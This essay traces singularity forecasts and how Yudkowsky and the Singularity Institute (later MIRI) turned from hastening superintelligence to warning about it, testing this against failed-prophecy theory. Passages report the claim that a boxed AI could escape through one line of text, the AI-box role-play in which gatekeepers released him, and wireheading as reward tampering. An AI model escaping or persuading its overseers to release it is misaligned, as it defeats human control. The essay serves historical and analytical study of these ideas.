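Writers who hoped to see the singularity may have chosen assumptions that placed it within their lifetimes. Hope may also have affected who wrote about it, because someone whose calculation put it a century after his death had little reason to publish. Or hope may have had no effect, and the dates may have come from trends in computing and a habit of guessing a few decades ahead.

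Writers' hopes of living to see superintelligence could have influenced their dates, since a different estimate of the brain's power or of the doubling time could move a date by a decade or more. Kurzweil is the most likely example. He expects human-level AI when he is 81, and he expects medicine to extend people's lives as fast as they age in the following decade, when he will be between 82 and 91. But between 1988 and 1998, Moravec moved his date for cheap machines to rival the brain from 2030, when he would be 82, to about 2040, when he would be 92. The two dates refer to slightly different events, but a man who wanted to live to see them would hardly have revised in that direction. The lack of any correlation with age in the larger database is stronger evidence than either case.

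There is better evidence that the people who publish dates are not typical. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people who had not volunteered an opinion, and the survey dates were about a decade later. The difference was clear in about half of the surveys, while the rest roughly matched the statements. Among people who made predictions after 2000, the median date for AI researchers in general was 18 years later than for those working on general AI.

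This sort of selection can have causes other than hope of survival. People with surprising opinions are keener to announce them, and people who think AI is near are more likely to work on it. If hope of survival had caused the selection, older people with distant dates would have stayed silent, and the database would show older people predicting shorter waits. It does not, which suggests that people who expect AI soon are more likely to speak up, whatever their age.

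For any one writer, the match between date and lifespan may be a coincidence. Three of the five belonged to a generation that would be about eighty when, on the usual extrapolations, computers would match the brain. AI Impacts proposed testing for wishful thinking without using lifespans, by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Yudkowsky, for example, longed for the singularity in 2001 and expected it within twenty years. By 2021 he feared it, yet he still implied a median well before 2050, the year he turns 71. If he had set his dates by his wishes, he should have moved the event past his death. One case cannot settle the question, though, and fear may also bias a date, because a warning seems more urgent when the danger is near.

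## How did the Singularity Institute turn from hastening superintelligence to warning about it?

Like Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute went from hoping for superintelligence to fearing it, but it changed more slowly. For years it promoted the singularity and warned about it at the same time. Now called MIRI, it wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote about his own change of mind in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008, which readers can compare with his mailing list posts from the period they describe.

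### The case for hurrying

When Yudkowsky, then 17, announced "Staring Into The Singularity" in November 1996, he offered the Extropians an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. He explained how he came to think this way in a 2008 post, *My Childhood Death Spiral*. His parents had told him that experience mattered more than intelligence, and he had concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. He had also worked out his own moral code by reasoning. When someone asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought it was obvious that a far more intelligent mind would have far better morals.

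In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* Yudkowsky admitted that he had taken a mysterious view of morality in 1997, and in *That Tiny Note of Discord* he summarised the argument he built on it. Either life has a meaning or it does not. If it has one, a superintelligence will understand it better than people can and act on it. If it has none, nothing people do matters, so they can leave that case out of their plans. Suppose that the chance that life has a meaning is p, and that a superintelligence would then achieve something of value V. The argument amounts to:

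value of building it = p × V + (1 − p) × 0

This is positive however small p is, so he could be very unsure about morality and still be sure that people should build a superintelligence.

He later saw that he had confused what is right with an argument that would compel any mind. He had left out the case in which a superintelligence understands perfectly what people value but has no reason to care. If that case has probability q, and people would lose everything they value, a loss of L, the sum becomes p × V − q × L. The decision then depends on q, which he had not tried to estimate.

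His posts from the time support this account. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written in September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled having been sure that the "Powers" (superintelligences) would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but he now thought that ethical Powers might take people apart for spare atoms. He added that, as his argument implies, the chances of such outcomes could vary between 0 and 90 per cent with little effect on his dedication to the singularity. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

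So in 1998 he had already accepted that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he had not yet considered that nothing worthwhile might replace them.

### Bostrom's objection

In December 1998, Bostrom argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. He rejected the premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is, and argued that a superintelligence might recognise good and bad without being motivated to act on the difference, since some very intelligent people are wicked. He wanted its designers to give it strong moral drives and a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

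Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that nobody could foresee all the consequences of a fixed rule. A machine that had to preserve "humans" under too rigid a definition might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. Any errors in the rules would either cancel out, in which case the AI would reach the right answers anyway, or build up without limit. He put the chance that such constraints could lead to a good outcome at 1 per cent, then lowered it to one in 10,000 because people who enhanced their own intelligence would need the same constraints. He wanted the AI to look for correct answers instead.

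Yudkowsky also wrote that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be immoral. He held that delay always did harm, and that circumstances affected only how much.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should define a moral system that values their own survival, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. To guard against rigid rules, they could let democratic decisions overrule its other laws. He also thought that protecting people was sensible insurance in case human life turned out to have great moral value. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

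Bostrom was right that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, and Yudkowsky came to agree. He was also right that a slightly wrong instruction could be disastrous, and this later became one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for fearing superintelligence.

By then Yudkowsky had a further reason to hurry. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalled a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons. When some spoke of unassailable diamond walls, he pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and he realised for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so risk was already one reason for his hurry in the plan of 2000. In 2008 he regarded this as a failure to rethink, because he had been planning to build AI at full speed anyway and had only found a new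 reason to do it.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky defined success in that plan as the existence of at least one superhuman mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. He wrote that billions of deaths on the way would probably count as "at least a partial failure". He did not want politicians involved, and he advised his supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed. He thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

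By September 2000, less than six weeks after the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky had begun to write differently about the AI's goals. Mike Lorrey, a member of the Extropians list, suggested that people could limit what a superintelligence could do in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that a single line of text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory would be enough for it to escape. He wrote that trial-and-error research was impossible because the designers had to get it right the first time. He argued that they should build an AI that was "one's friend", so that they could trust it to recover from their mistakes.

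He later acted out the point about containment. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he played an imprisoned AI in March and July 2002 against two volunteer gatekeepers, and both let him out. The experiments show that someone who expects to keep an AI locked up may change his mind, though two conversations between people show little about machines.

In April 2001 the Singularity Institute released a draft of the document that became *Creating Friendly AI*, after eight months of work. At 740 kilobytes, it was more than twice as long as the rest of Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI. He published version 1.0 on 15 June, a day after the Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI. Among the topics were:

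- top-level goals that the AI treats as uncertain, with what its programmers tell it as evidence about them
- ethical injunctions, which are rules meant to hold even when the AI's reasoning points the other way
- wireheading, where an AI gets its reward by tampering with the measure of success instead of doing the task

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought it immoral to ensure that superintelligences would be kind to people, but by 2001 he had written a book-length document on how to do it. In its table of contents, he marked "selective support" with a plus sign and "relinquishment", meaning giving up the technology, with a minus sign, and he did not tell anyone in the document to slow down.

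### The change of late 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that late in 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He credited this realisation to a new understanding of optimisation, the process by which a system steers towards some outcomes rather than others. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also didn't excuse himself for never having had working code, because he had fully intended to write it.

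He had known about Friendly AI for two years by then and had still not stopped. He gave two reasons. In his field, people respected those who said they were ready to write code and looked down on those who said they weren't. More importantly, he had never really believed that the future could be lost. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but does not wear a seat belt.

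This made him decide not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. He had argued that it was reasonable to go ahead without complete knowledge, since a rival who cared nothing for Friendliness might otherwise finish first. But a good reason to step on a piece of ground does not remove a landmine from it, and being more careful than one's rivals does not help if everyone falls short of the required standard.

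Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful team would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there was no point in getting to a bad outcome faster. Legg's objection is strongest if the careful team cannot influence anyone else, because then its caution protects nobody. The only remedy in that case is to slow the other teams down too, which Yudkowsky was not yet proposing.

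### Checking the memoir

Yudkowsky was writing about six years after the event and referred to his younger selves as though they were other people, such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001". He wanted to teach his readers to reason better, and each post in the series ends in a lesson. With that purpose, he may have remembered a gradual change as a sudden one. The date is also uncertain, since *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the series by Yudkowsky and Ruby, places the final change in 2003, not late 2002.

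Yudkowsky's earlier messages confirm that he had held the belief he later said he had given up. In December 2004, four years before the memoir, he mentioned on SL4 that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, remembered him in the early years as "more excited than frightened". Goertzel's impression was that Yudkowsky hoped to solve the problem of a friendly AI himself, well before anyone else built an unfriendly one. Goertzel was also writing from memory, and he was by then an opponent.

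The evidence for a complete stop in late 2002 is weaker. On 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research into enhancing human intelligence if someone would pay at least $100 million a year for it. He said that nobody would and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking", so the Institute was working on AI. The commenter who later found this message could not tell whether he wrote it before or after his change of mind. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the Institute needed bright programmers, and in 2005 he was still recruiting for the project. The Institute cancelled the Flare programming language in 2003, but it did not give up the aim of building a superintelligence.

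Yudkowsky's arguments show the change more clearly. In May 2003 he was debating with Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who wanted to give AI the goal of human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language. As Hibbard quoted him, Yudkowsky answered that an enormous number of tiny mannequins would satisfy this goal. The AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with them. He had made a similar point to Bostrom in 1998, when he warned against a rigid definition of "human", but he had concluded then that people should not try to give a superintelligence their own values, whereas by 2003 he thought they had to find a much better way of doing it.

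By October, Yudkowsky (2003) was joking about how attempts to build a Friendly AI could fail. *HUMOR* gives rules for a role-playing game in which players who badly botch a Friendly AI roll three ten-sided dice to find out what it does to them.

Yudkowsky still opposed government control, while Hibbard thought unregulated AI would very probably be unsafe. According to Hibbard, Yudkowsky challenged him to name a specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe singularity, and claimed that no supporter of regulation had ever done so. In *SIAI critique*, his page on the dispute, Hibbard says he drafted one at the Institute's request. He also reports Goertzel's suggestion that their real disagreement was about how fast a singularity would happen. If it takes years, officials can watch it and correct mistakes, but if it takes days, the designers get only one attempt.

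In May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a new goal for a Friendly AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Roughly, the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on that. As in 1998, he wanted the machine to find answers that its programmers did not know, but it would now look for them in human wishes rather than in an objective morality that might have no place for humans.

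### The Institute's changing mission

The Institute's descriptions of its purpose changed gradually. Most of the wordings below come from the *Timeline*, and the one for 2011 is from the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011):

| Period | Stated mission, shortened |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| From 2007 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying general AI |
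| 2010 to 2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, support researchers in the field, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technologies |
| 2011 plan | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society |
| From 2013 | Ensure that it has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice, and by building one if necessary |

In 2000 the Institute aimed to create an AI. In 2010 it aimed to develop the theory of one, and in 2011 to influence an event that others might bring about. Even in 2013 it kept the option of building a superintelligence itself, "as necessary". Yudkowsky, too, still intended in 2011 to finish the theory, write the program and run it.

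The Institute was meanwhile becoming better known. It appointed Tyler Emerson executive director in 2004 and moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations that winter. Its Singularity Summits ran every year from 2006 to 2012, and by 2011 they attracted about 1,000 people and were beginning to make a profit. Speakers included Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Peter Norvig of Google. Although the Institute was already worried about advanced technology, it used the events to highlight the opportunities as well as the risks.

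The Institute even paid for attempts to build general AI. In September 2007 it made Goertzel its director of research, although he was predicting a singularity within nine years and running his own AI company. In July 2008 the Institute and Goertzel's company backed OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. Eleven interns worked on it that summer. Two months later Yudkowsky published his account of why he had stopped trying to hasten superintelligence. OpenCog remained central to Goertzel's work at the Institute until 2010.

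By August 2011 the Institute's leaders had put safety first among their values. They compared superintelligence to a bridge that engineers build stronger than necessary, and described the Institute as the only organisation devoted to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Their top priority was research on "creating a positive singularity". They set no year for building anything, but their list of research still to do included estimating the prospects for general AI.

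In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Institute, questioning whether its speculative work could produce measurable results. The executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was already moving the Institute from advocacy towards research. In November it held its first workshop on logic, probability and how an AI could reason about itself. In December Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced it was taking over the Summit. On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

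### From research to a call to stop

MIRI spent most of the next decade on mathematics. Its researchers studied how an ideal agent should make decisions and how it should reason when it cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. In 2016 they published "Logical Induction", their best-known result on the second problem. Open Philanthropy, which later published the forecast that Yudkowsky attacked, gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

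In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its new research private by default because it worried that others could misuse the results. This was the opposite of the open-source development that Yudkowsky had proposed in 2000.

Yudkowsky then lost confidence that research would be enough. In 2022 he published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster, and in 2023 he called for a halt to advanced AI development. MIRI set up an AI governance team in 2024. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares asked governments to agree on an international ban.

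The Institute's position on government has therefore reversed. In 2000 Yudkowsky advised his supporters to evade AI regulation if they could not prevent it, and in 2003 he doubted that anyone could name a useful rule. MIRI now wants a rule that applies to every country, and the book's title applies even to careful builders, including the project the Institute once hoped to run. But Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster from a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, so they could still welcome one built with much better methods.

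### Those who did not turn

Bostrom was already arguing for safeguards in 1998, so he had no comparable reversal. His 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, listed a badly programmed superintelligence among them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued, as he had to Yudkowsky, that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its designers would choose its original motives, so it was crucial to make those motives friendly to humans. His book *Superintelligence* brought this argument to a wide audience in 2014.

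Goertzel kept building AI. He had thought about its dangers before he joined the Institute, and *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) discussed how to manage the arrival of AI that respects people's wishes. But he never accepted that catastrophe was the likely result. In his 2015 review, he argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown terrible outcomes to be possible but often wrote as if they had shown them to be likely. His other main objection was that they treated the dangers of reward-maximising machines as dangers of AI in general. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory that intelligence is a process that keeps reorganising itself as it interacts with its surroundings.

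Goertzel's objection about likelihood has some merit, because showing that a machine could have almost any goal does not show which goals its makers will give it. But Bostrom did not need a high probability. By Goertzel's own summary of the argument, even a 1 per cent chance that human-level AI is near would make the risk serious. Goertzel's alternative theory helps only if developers build machines of that kind. He also disliked the idea that a small elite might develop advanced AI in secret, which he found stated openly in Yudkowsky's writing and in the background of Bostrom's.

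They agreed about much of the future. Goertzel expected human-level AI within one to two decades of 2015, sooner than most of the experts in a survey he had helped to run. Like Bostrom and unlike Kurzweil, he expected much less than 16 years to pass between human-level AI and the singularity. In 2026 he was still arguing that people should build human-level AI faster.

Kurzweil discussed the dangers of new technology in his 2005 book, but he remains an optimist. He expects people to merge with their machines by 2045, so the superintelligence he foresees is largely enhanced humans. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, fear a separate mind with goals of its own. The Institute still hoped to place articles on Kurzweil's website in 2011, and he spoke at its last Summit in 2012.

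Most of the transhumanist organisations around these writers changed or disappeared. The Extropy Institute, which had grown out of the circle around the Extropians list, closed in 2006. The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded in 1998, renamed itself Humanity+. The Singularity Institute had sponsored the association's conferences in 2004 and 2005, but in its 2011 plan it looked for money and recruits mainly among people interested in making charity more effective and readers of LessWrong, Yudkowsky's website on rationality. Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in 2024.

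## Was the turn to AI risk a response to failed dates?

Yudkowsky wanted to finish a superintelligence by 2005, and then by 2010. Nobody had built one by either date, and by 2011 the Singularity Institute was presenting itself as an organisation that studied the dangers of AI. Someone who knows only these facts may suspect that the institute turned to warnings because the promised superintelligence had not arrived.

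The suspicion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that missed dates made the writers change their minds. The second is that the new position protected them from embarrassment over those dates. That protection could help explain why they kept the position even if it played no part in why they adopted it.

### The theory of failed prophecy

The best-known theory of how people react to a failed prediction comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers to join the group and waited with its members.

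According to the book, Martin received a new message in the early hours of the 21st that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Until then the members had turned away most reporters, but now they contacted the press themselves. The psychologists explained this change by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something they believe conflicts with something they know. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy cannot easily admit that it was false, but she can ease the discomfort by finding converts, because each one makes the belief seem more likely to be true.

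The theory predicts this reaction only under five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, summarise:

1. Members believe the prediction with deep conviction.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are difficult to undo.
3. It is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. There is undeniable evidence that it was wrong.
5. Members have the support of fellow believers.

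The singularity writers met these conditions only in part. Clemmensen's forecast of a singularity by 2006 was specific, and events refuted it. But he had called the year arbitrary, and nothing suggests that he gave up a job or a home for it. Yudkowsky committed much more, organising his working life around building a superintelligence. But 2005 was a target, and missing it did not refute his beliefs. His forecast, a range from 2005 to 2020, could not be proved wrong until the end of 2020.

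### What later studies found

Other researchers looked for the same reaction and mostly did not find it. Hardyck and Braden reported in 1962 that a group of Pentecostals did not turn to recruiting after the apocalypse they expected did not happen. Two later studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting.

Balch and his colleagues observed a small Baha'i sect in Montana between 1980 and 1996. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted a nuclear war for 29 April 1980. By 1995 he and his deputy, Neal Chase, had made 20 predictions. The sect met all five conditions in 1980, when members built fallout shelters and distributed thousands of leaflets. After the date passed, Jensen urged members to teach as never before and brought a box of books for them to hand out. Nobody took any, and recruiting stopped.

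The two leaders behaved much as Festinger's theory predicts. They issued new press releases after each failure, and in 1994, when most of the 20 predicted dates had passed, Chase claimed a perfect record. Their followers gradually lost interest. Members made hardly any preparations for 1986, when Jensen expected Halley's comet to hit the earth, and protected themselves in advance by saying that the prediction might be a test of faith or that Jensen was only a man. By 1996 the researchers found one member who still strongly emphasized the dates. The theory did not distinguish leaders from followers or cover repeated failures.

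Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that Festinger and his colleagues had misunderstood what holds such groups together. A prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships, so a group can lose it and keep the rest. He also thought that members rarely admit a failure and instead decide that the event happened in a way nobody could see. Members of the Universal Link, a movement that began in England, expected a visible event involving nuclear energy by Christmas morning 1967. A year later, one of its American members was describing a great outpouring of spiritual energy that people felt but did not understand, which nobody could check.

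According to Melton, Joseph Zygmunt, who had studied the Jehovah's Witnesses, listed three ways a group can respond to a failed date: set a new date, blame something for the delay, or claim that the event wholly or partly happened. Goertzel's remark in 2026 that humanity had not tried resembles blaming something for the delay, though from early on he had made his ten-year forecast conditional on trying.

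Scholars drew different lessons from these studies. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) objects that the studies reduced Festinger's work to a single test of whether believers recruit. Dein (2001) reports both empirical and theoretical criticism of the theory in *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails*, a study of the Lubavitch movement in Hasidic Judaism. In his survey, Dawson (1999) still gave the familiar description of Martin's group as a faithful core that redoubled its efforts to convince others. He warned against relying on that one group but concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy.

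Thomas Kelly (not the Kelly of the Maes-Garreau Point) disputes even this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025). Groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that vanish, so the published cases make survival look more common than it is. Even among those cases, he found, the group most often ended. Melton had offered five examples of survival. By Kelly's count, two of those groups broke up at once, a third lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth.

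### The archival critique

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) also returns to the original case, comparing the book with a recently unsealed box of research notes in Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The theory requires the group to have recruited little before the flood date and much more afterwards. Yet Charles Laughead, a doctor who was one of Martin's two main followers, had sent out a letter about the prophecy in August 1954. The book says that apparently none of its more than fifty recipients published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine, with a sequel in October. In his notes for 18 December, three days before the predicted flood, Riecken recorded "a great deal of proselytizing". The book also treats similar events differently. It includes the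 hour or more that Martin spent explaining her beliefs to a salesman of cemetery plots in early December in a period of little recruiting, but counts the hour and a half she spent with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, after a first saucer had failed to appear, as evidence of intense recruiting.

The psychologists also influenced the events they were studying. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, and walked out. He then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that the flood had been called off.

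The belief did not last long afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. The group broke up. Kelly examined 24 volumes of her later teachings and found no defense of the prediction.

Some readers think Kelly claims too much. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the focus on recruiting was narrow and that the Laugheads and Martin had become more committed to UFOs in general. He thought the study's flaws did less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly supposed. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter who had read neither the book nor the archive also suspected Kelly of overstating the discrepancy.

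Kelly's own evidence is consistent with a milder version of the theory. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was "our spirits that were lifted", which is close to the invisible fulfilment Melton described and hard to call a plain admission of error. The prediction that believers recruit harder after a prophecy fails has much less support, because it rests mainly on a case that Kelly has undermined, and most attempts to repeat it failed. If singularity writers had preached more after their dates passed, their reaction would have been unusual, and the theory would not be enough to explain it.

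In his other article, which offers a more useful comparison, Kelly argues that groups fare better after a failed prophecy if it came from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if it came from one person's revelations. Most singularity dates came from computing trends that anyone could look up, so a writer whose date passed could keep the trend and recalculate the date. Clemmensen did not base his year on a trend, and he is the only one whose later views are unknown. This fits Kelly's pattern, but one case is very weak evidence.

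### Is belief in the singularity a religion?

Critics have applied ideas from the study of religion to the singularity because its promises sound religious. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, and found the same hope of leaving a flawed world and a weak body for a perfect world and a purified body. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, warned in a 2008 collection on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited that such hopes and fears can make people too optimistic, too pessimistic or too passive about real dangers.

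In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), written for The Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell treats the optimists and the pessimists as two sects descended from Vinge's essay. Kurzweil's followers expect something like the Rapture, in which believers rise to heaven, while Yudkowsky and those he influenced fear the day of judgment. Farrell counts 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto of Marc Andreessen, an investor who champions faster progress. He mainly objects that the quarrel is crowding out practical questions about AI.

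A reader replied that Farrell's remarks about Yudkowsky's lack of schooling and his Harry Potter fiction were personal attacks irrelevant to his arguments. The reader also thought Farrell had described Vinge's idea too narrowly, because AI is only one possible cause of the acceleration Vinge described.

An older argument of this kind took place in the comments under *The Superlative Summary* in 2007. One commenter conceded that singularitarians and religious believers had similar motives, but said the same was true of people who take antibiotics and people who take homeopathic remedies. Both groups want to get well, but only one has a treatment that works, so one has to examine the treatment. His opponent answered that nobody inside the movement could examine it impartially because it was a cult, which he defined as a group whose leader nobody may challenge and everybody considers infallible.

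That definition does not fit the mailing lists well. Hanson, Bostrom, Leitl and Samantha Atkins all challenged Yudkowsky in public, and Legg disputed his reasons for caution. The opponent's reply also leaves no possible defence, because he can attribute whatever a member says to the cult.

If Farrell's religious reading is right, the optimists and pessimists share one story, in which a godlike intelligence ends ordinary history, and differ only about whether the story ends well. Someone could therefore move from optimism to pessimism without any predicted date having failed. In 1998 Yudkowsky already accepted that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he thought the outcome could still be good. He later changed his view of what would be left if that happened.

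### The order of events

A missed date could have prompted a step in the turn to AI risk only if the date had passed before that step. The table lists the main steps alongside any of Yudkowsky's dates that had already passed.

| Step in the turn | When | Yudkowsky's dates already past |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute begins with the mission of creating a Friendly AI | July 2000 | None |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | April to June 2001 | None |
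| Yudkowsky decides that his early proposals would have killed everyone | Late 2002 or 2003 | None |
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | May 2004 | None |
| The Institute's mission becomes developing the theory of safe AI | 2010 | 2005 and 2008 |
| Yudkowsky calls for a halt to advanced AI | 2023 | 2005, 2008, 2010 and 2020 |

Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would be kind at least two years before his earliest target passed, so missing that target cannot have caused the change. This is true for both dates he gives for the change, late 2002 in his memoir and 2003 in the index to the series.

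An earlier five-year delay had not made him more cautious. In the plan of January 2000, he admitted that 2005 was a tenuous hope and gave 2010 as the deadline, yet in the same document he was willing to count billions of deaths as a partial failure. This weakens the argument that he turned to AI risk because he could already see in 2002, with no working code, that he would not have a superintelligence by 2005.

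Yudkowsky's forecasts also became more confident as he grew more worried. In January 2001, midway through the eight months he spent drafting *Creating Friendly AI*, he moved his date from 2025 to 2008. He wrote in December 2002 that Moore's law was still ticking and that the Institute was therefore working on AI, which suggests that he feared having too little time. Critics suspect that failed dates led him to turn to AI risk, but the nearness of his dates may have influenced him instead, since someone who thinks he can build a superintelligence within seven years has a pressing reason to work out what it will want. This is only a plausible inference, because Yudkowsky did not give it as his reason.

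By contrast, when the Institute changed its mission in 2010, two of Yudkowsky's dates had passed and a third was about to. Disappointment could have contributed to the Institute's decision to develop a theory and leave open who would build the machine. But the timing fits other explanations equally well, such as Yudkowsky's long-held conviction that the theory had to come first.

The Institute's recruiting is a separate test of Festinger's theory, which predicts that believers recruit more after a prophecy fails. The Institute's recruiting began to increase before any target date had passed. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that it appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and an advocacy director in April 2004. During 2005 its staff spoke at Stanford University and at a conference on life extension. Its first Singularity Summit took place in May 2006,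 a few months after the year on Yudkowsky's T-shirts had ended, so comparing only 2001 with 2006 might wrongly suggest that the failed date prompted the recruiting. Kelly accuses Festinger and his colleagues of overlooking the same kind of earlier activity.

### The reasons Yudkowsky gave

Yudkowsky did not mention missed dates when he explained his change of mind. In his memoir, he attributed it to a better understanding of optimisation and morality. His other reason was research on the conjunction fallacy, which gives grounds for distrusting forecasts, but he did not point to any that had failed.

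Yudkowsky may not have known or reported his real motives in the memoir. He wrote it in 2008, after his first target date of 2005 had passed, and he had a reason to prefer an account in which an argument changed his mind. Messages from the time are better evidence. His exchanges with Bostrom in 1998, Lorrey in 2000 and Hibbard in 2003 all concern what a superintelligence would do, whenever it arrived. Bostrom objected that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, the main point that Yudkowsky later accepted, seven years before the first target date passed.

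This does not prove that the argument alone changed his mind, since he had rejected it in 1998 and something must have made him more receptive later. But the known objection and delay, and his later change, make sense without a failed date.

### Five writers compared

If failed dates tended to turn writers towards warning about AI, the writers whose dates had passed should worry most. The table divides five singularity writers by whether their best-known early date has passed and whether catastrophe became central to their writing.

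| | Catastrophe became central | Catastrophe did not become central |
|---|---|---|
| **Date has passed** | Yudkowsky | Clemmensen, Goertzel |
| **Date has not passed** | Bostrom | Kurzweil |

One of the three writers with a lapsed date is in the first column, as is one of the other two. If someone picked two of the five at random to be the worried ones, six of the ten possible pairs would contain one writer from each row, as here, so this is the most likely result if lapsed dates make no difference.

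The table could hardly have shown an effect in any case. Three of the ten pairs consist of two writers with lapsed dates, so a pair like that would come up by chance three times in ten. The table is more useful for its counterexamples. As far as anyone can tell, Clemmensen and Goertzel did not start predicting doom after their dates passed, and Bostrom worried about superintelligence without having missed a date.

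Several of these placements are debatable. Clemmensen's views after 2006 are unknown, and Goertzel's 2016 date was a conditional target. Bostrom belongs in the first column, but he never turned to AI risk, because he was arguing for safeguards within about a year of writing his paper on dates. Yudkowsky is in the top row only because of events after his change of mind. Judged on the evidence up to 2003, he would be in the bottom row, and none of the three writers whose dates lapsed would have turned to warning afterwards.

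Kelly's point about survivors also applies here. The five are well known because they wrote a lot or because others saved their writing. Someone who announced a date on the Extropians list in 1997, saw it pass and lost interest would be missing from the table. If that was the usual reaction, failed dates mostly led people to stop writing about the subject.

### Could the turn have worked as a shield?

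The timing shows that lapsed targets were not why Yudkowsky adopted Friendly AI. Critics can accept this and still make a good case that Friendly AI helped him when the targets did lapse.

Before the turn to AI risk, a project that aimed to build a superintelligence by 2010 and had not done so would have been late. After it, the same project could say that it was refusing to build one until it knew how to make it safe, so the lack of a machine became a sign of responsibility. The turn also helped by making the remaining work almost impossible to schedule. A team can set a date for finishing a program, but not for understanding a problem that people have only begun to describe.

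A warning about superintelligence also outlasts a promise of it by 2010, because the promise fails on 1 January 2011 and the warning is still as good as it was in 2001. Jensen's sect made a similar move when Chase argued that so many signs had pointed to disaster that he had a duty to warn people, even though the date was uncertain. If he had stayed silent and New York had been destroyed, he said, the blood would have been on his hands. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that nobody knows the date and that people must be warned now.

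The resemblance shows only that the two warnings have the same form. Public health officials rightly use the same reasoning about pandemics. Chase also kept naming dates that passed without incident, whereas Yudkowsky had stopped giving target dates long before his 2025 book.

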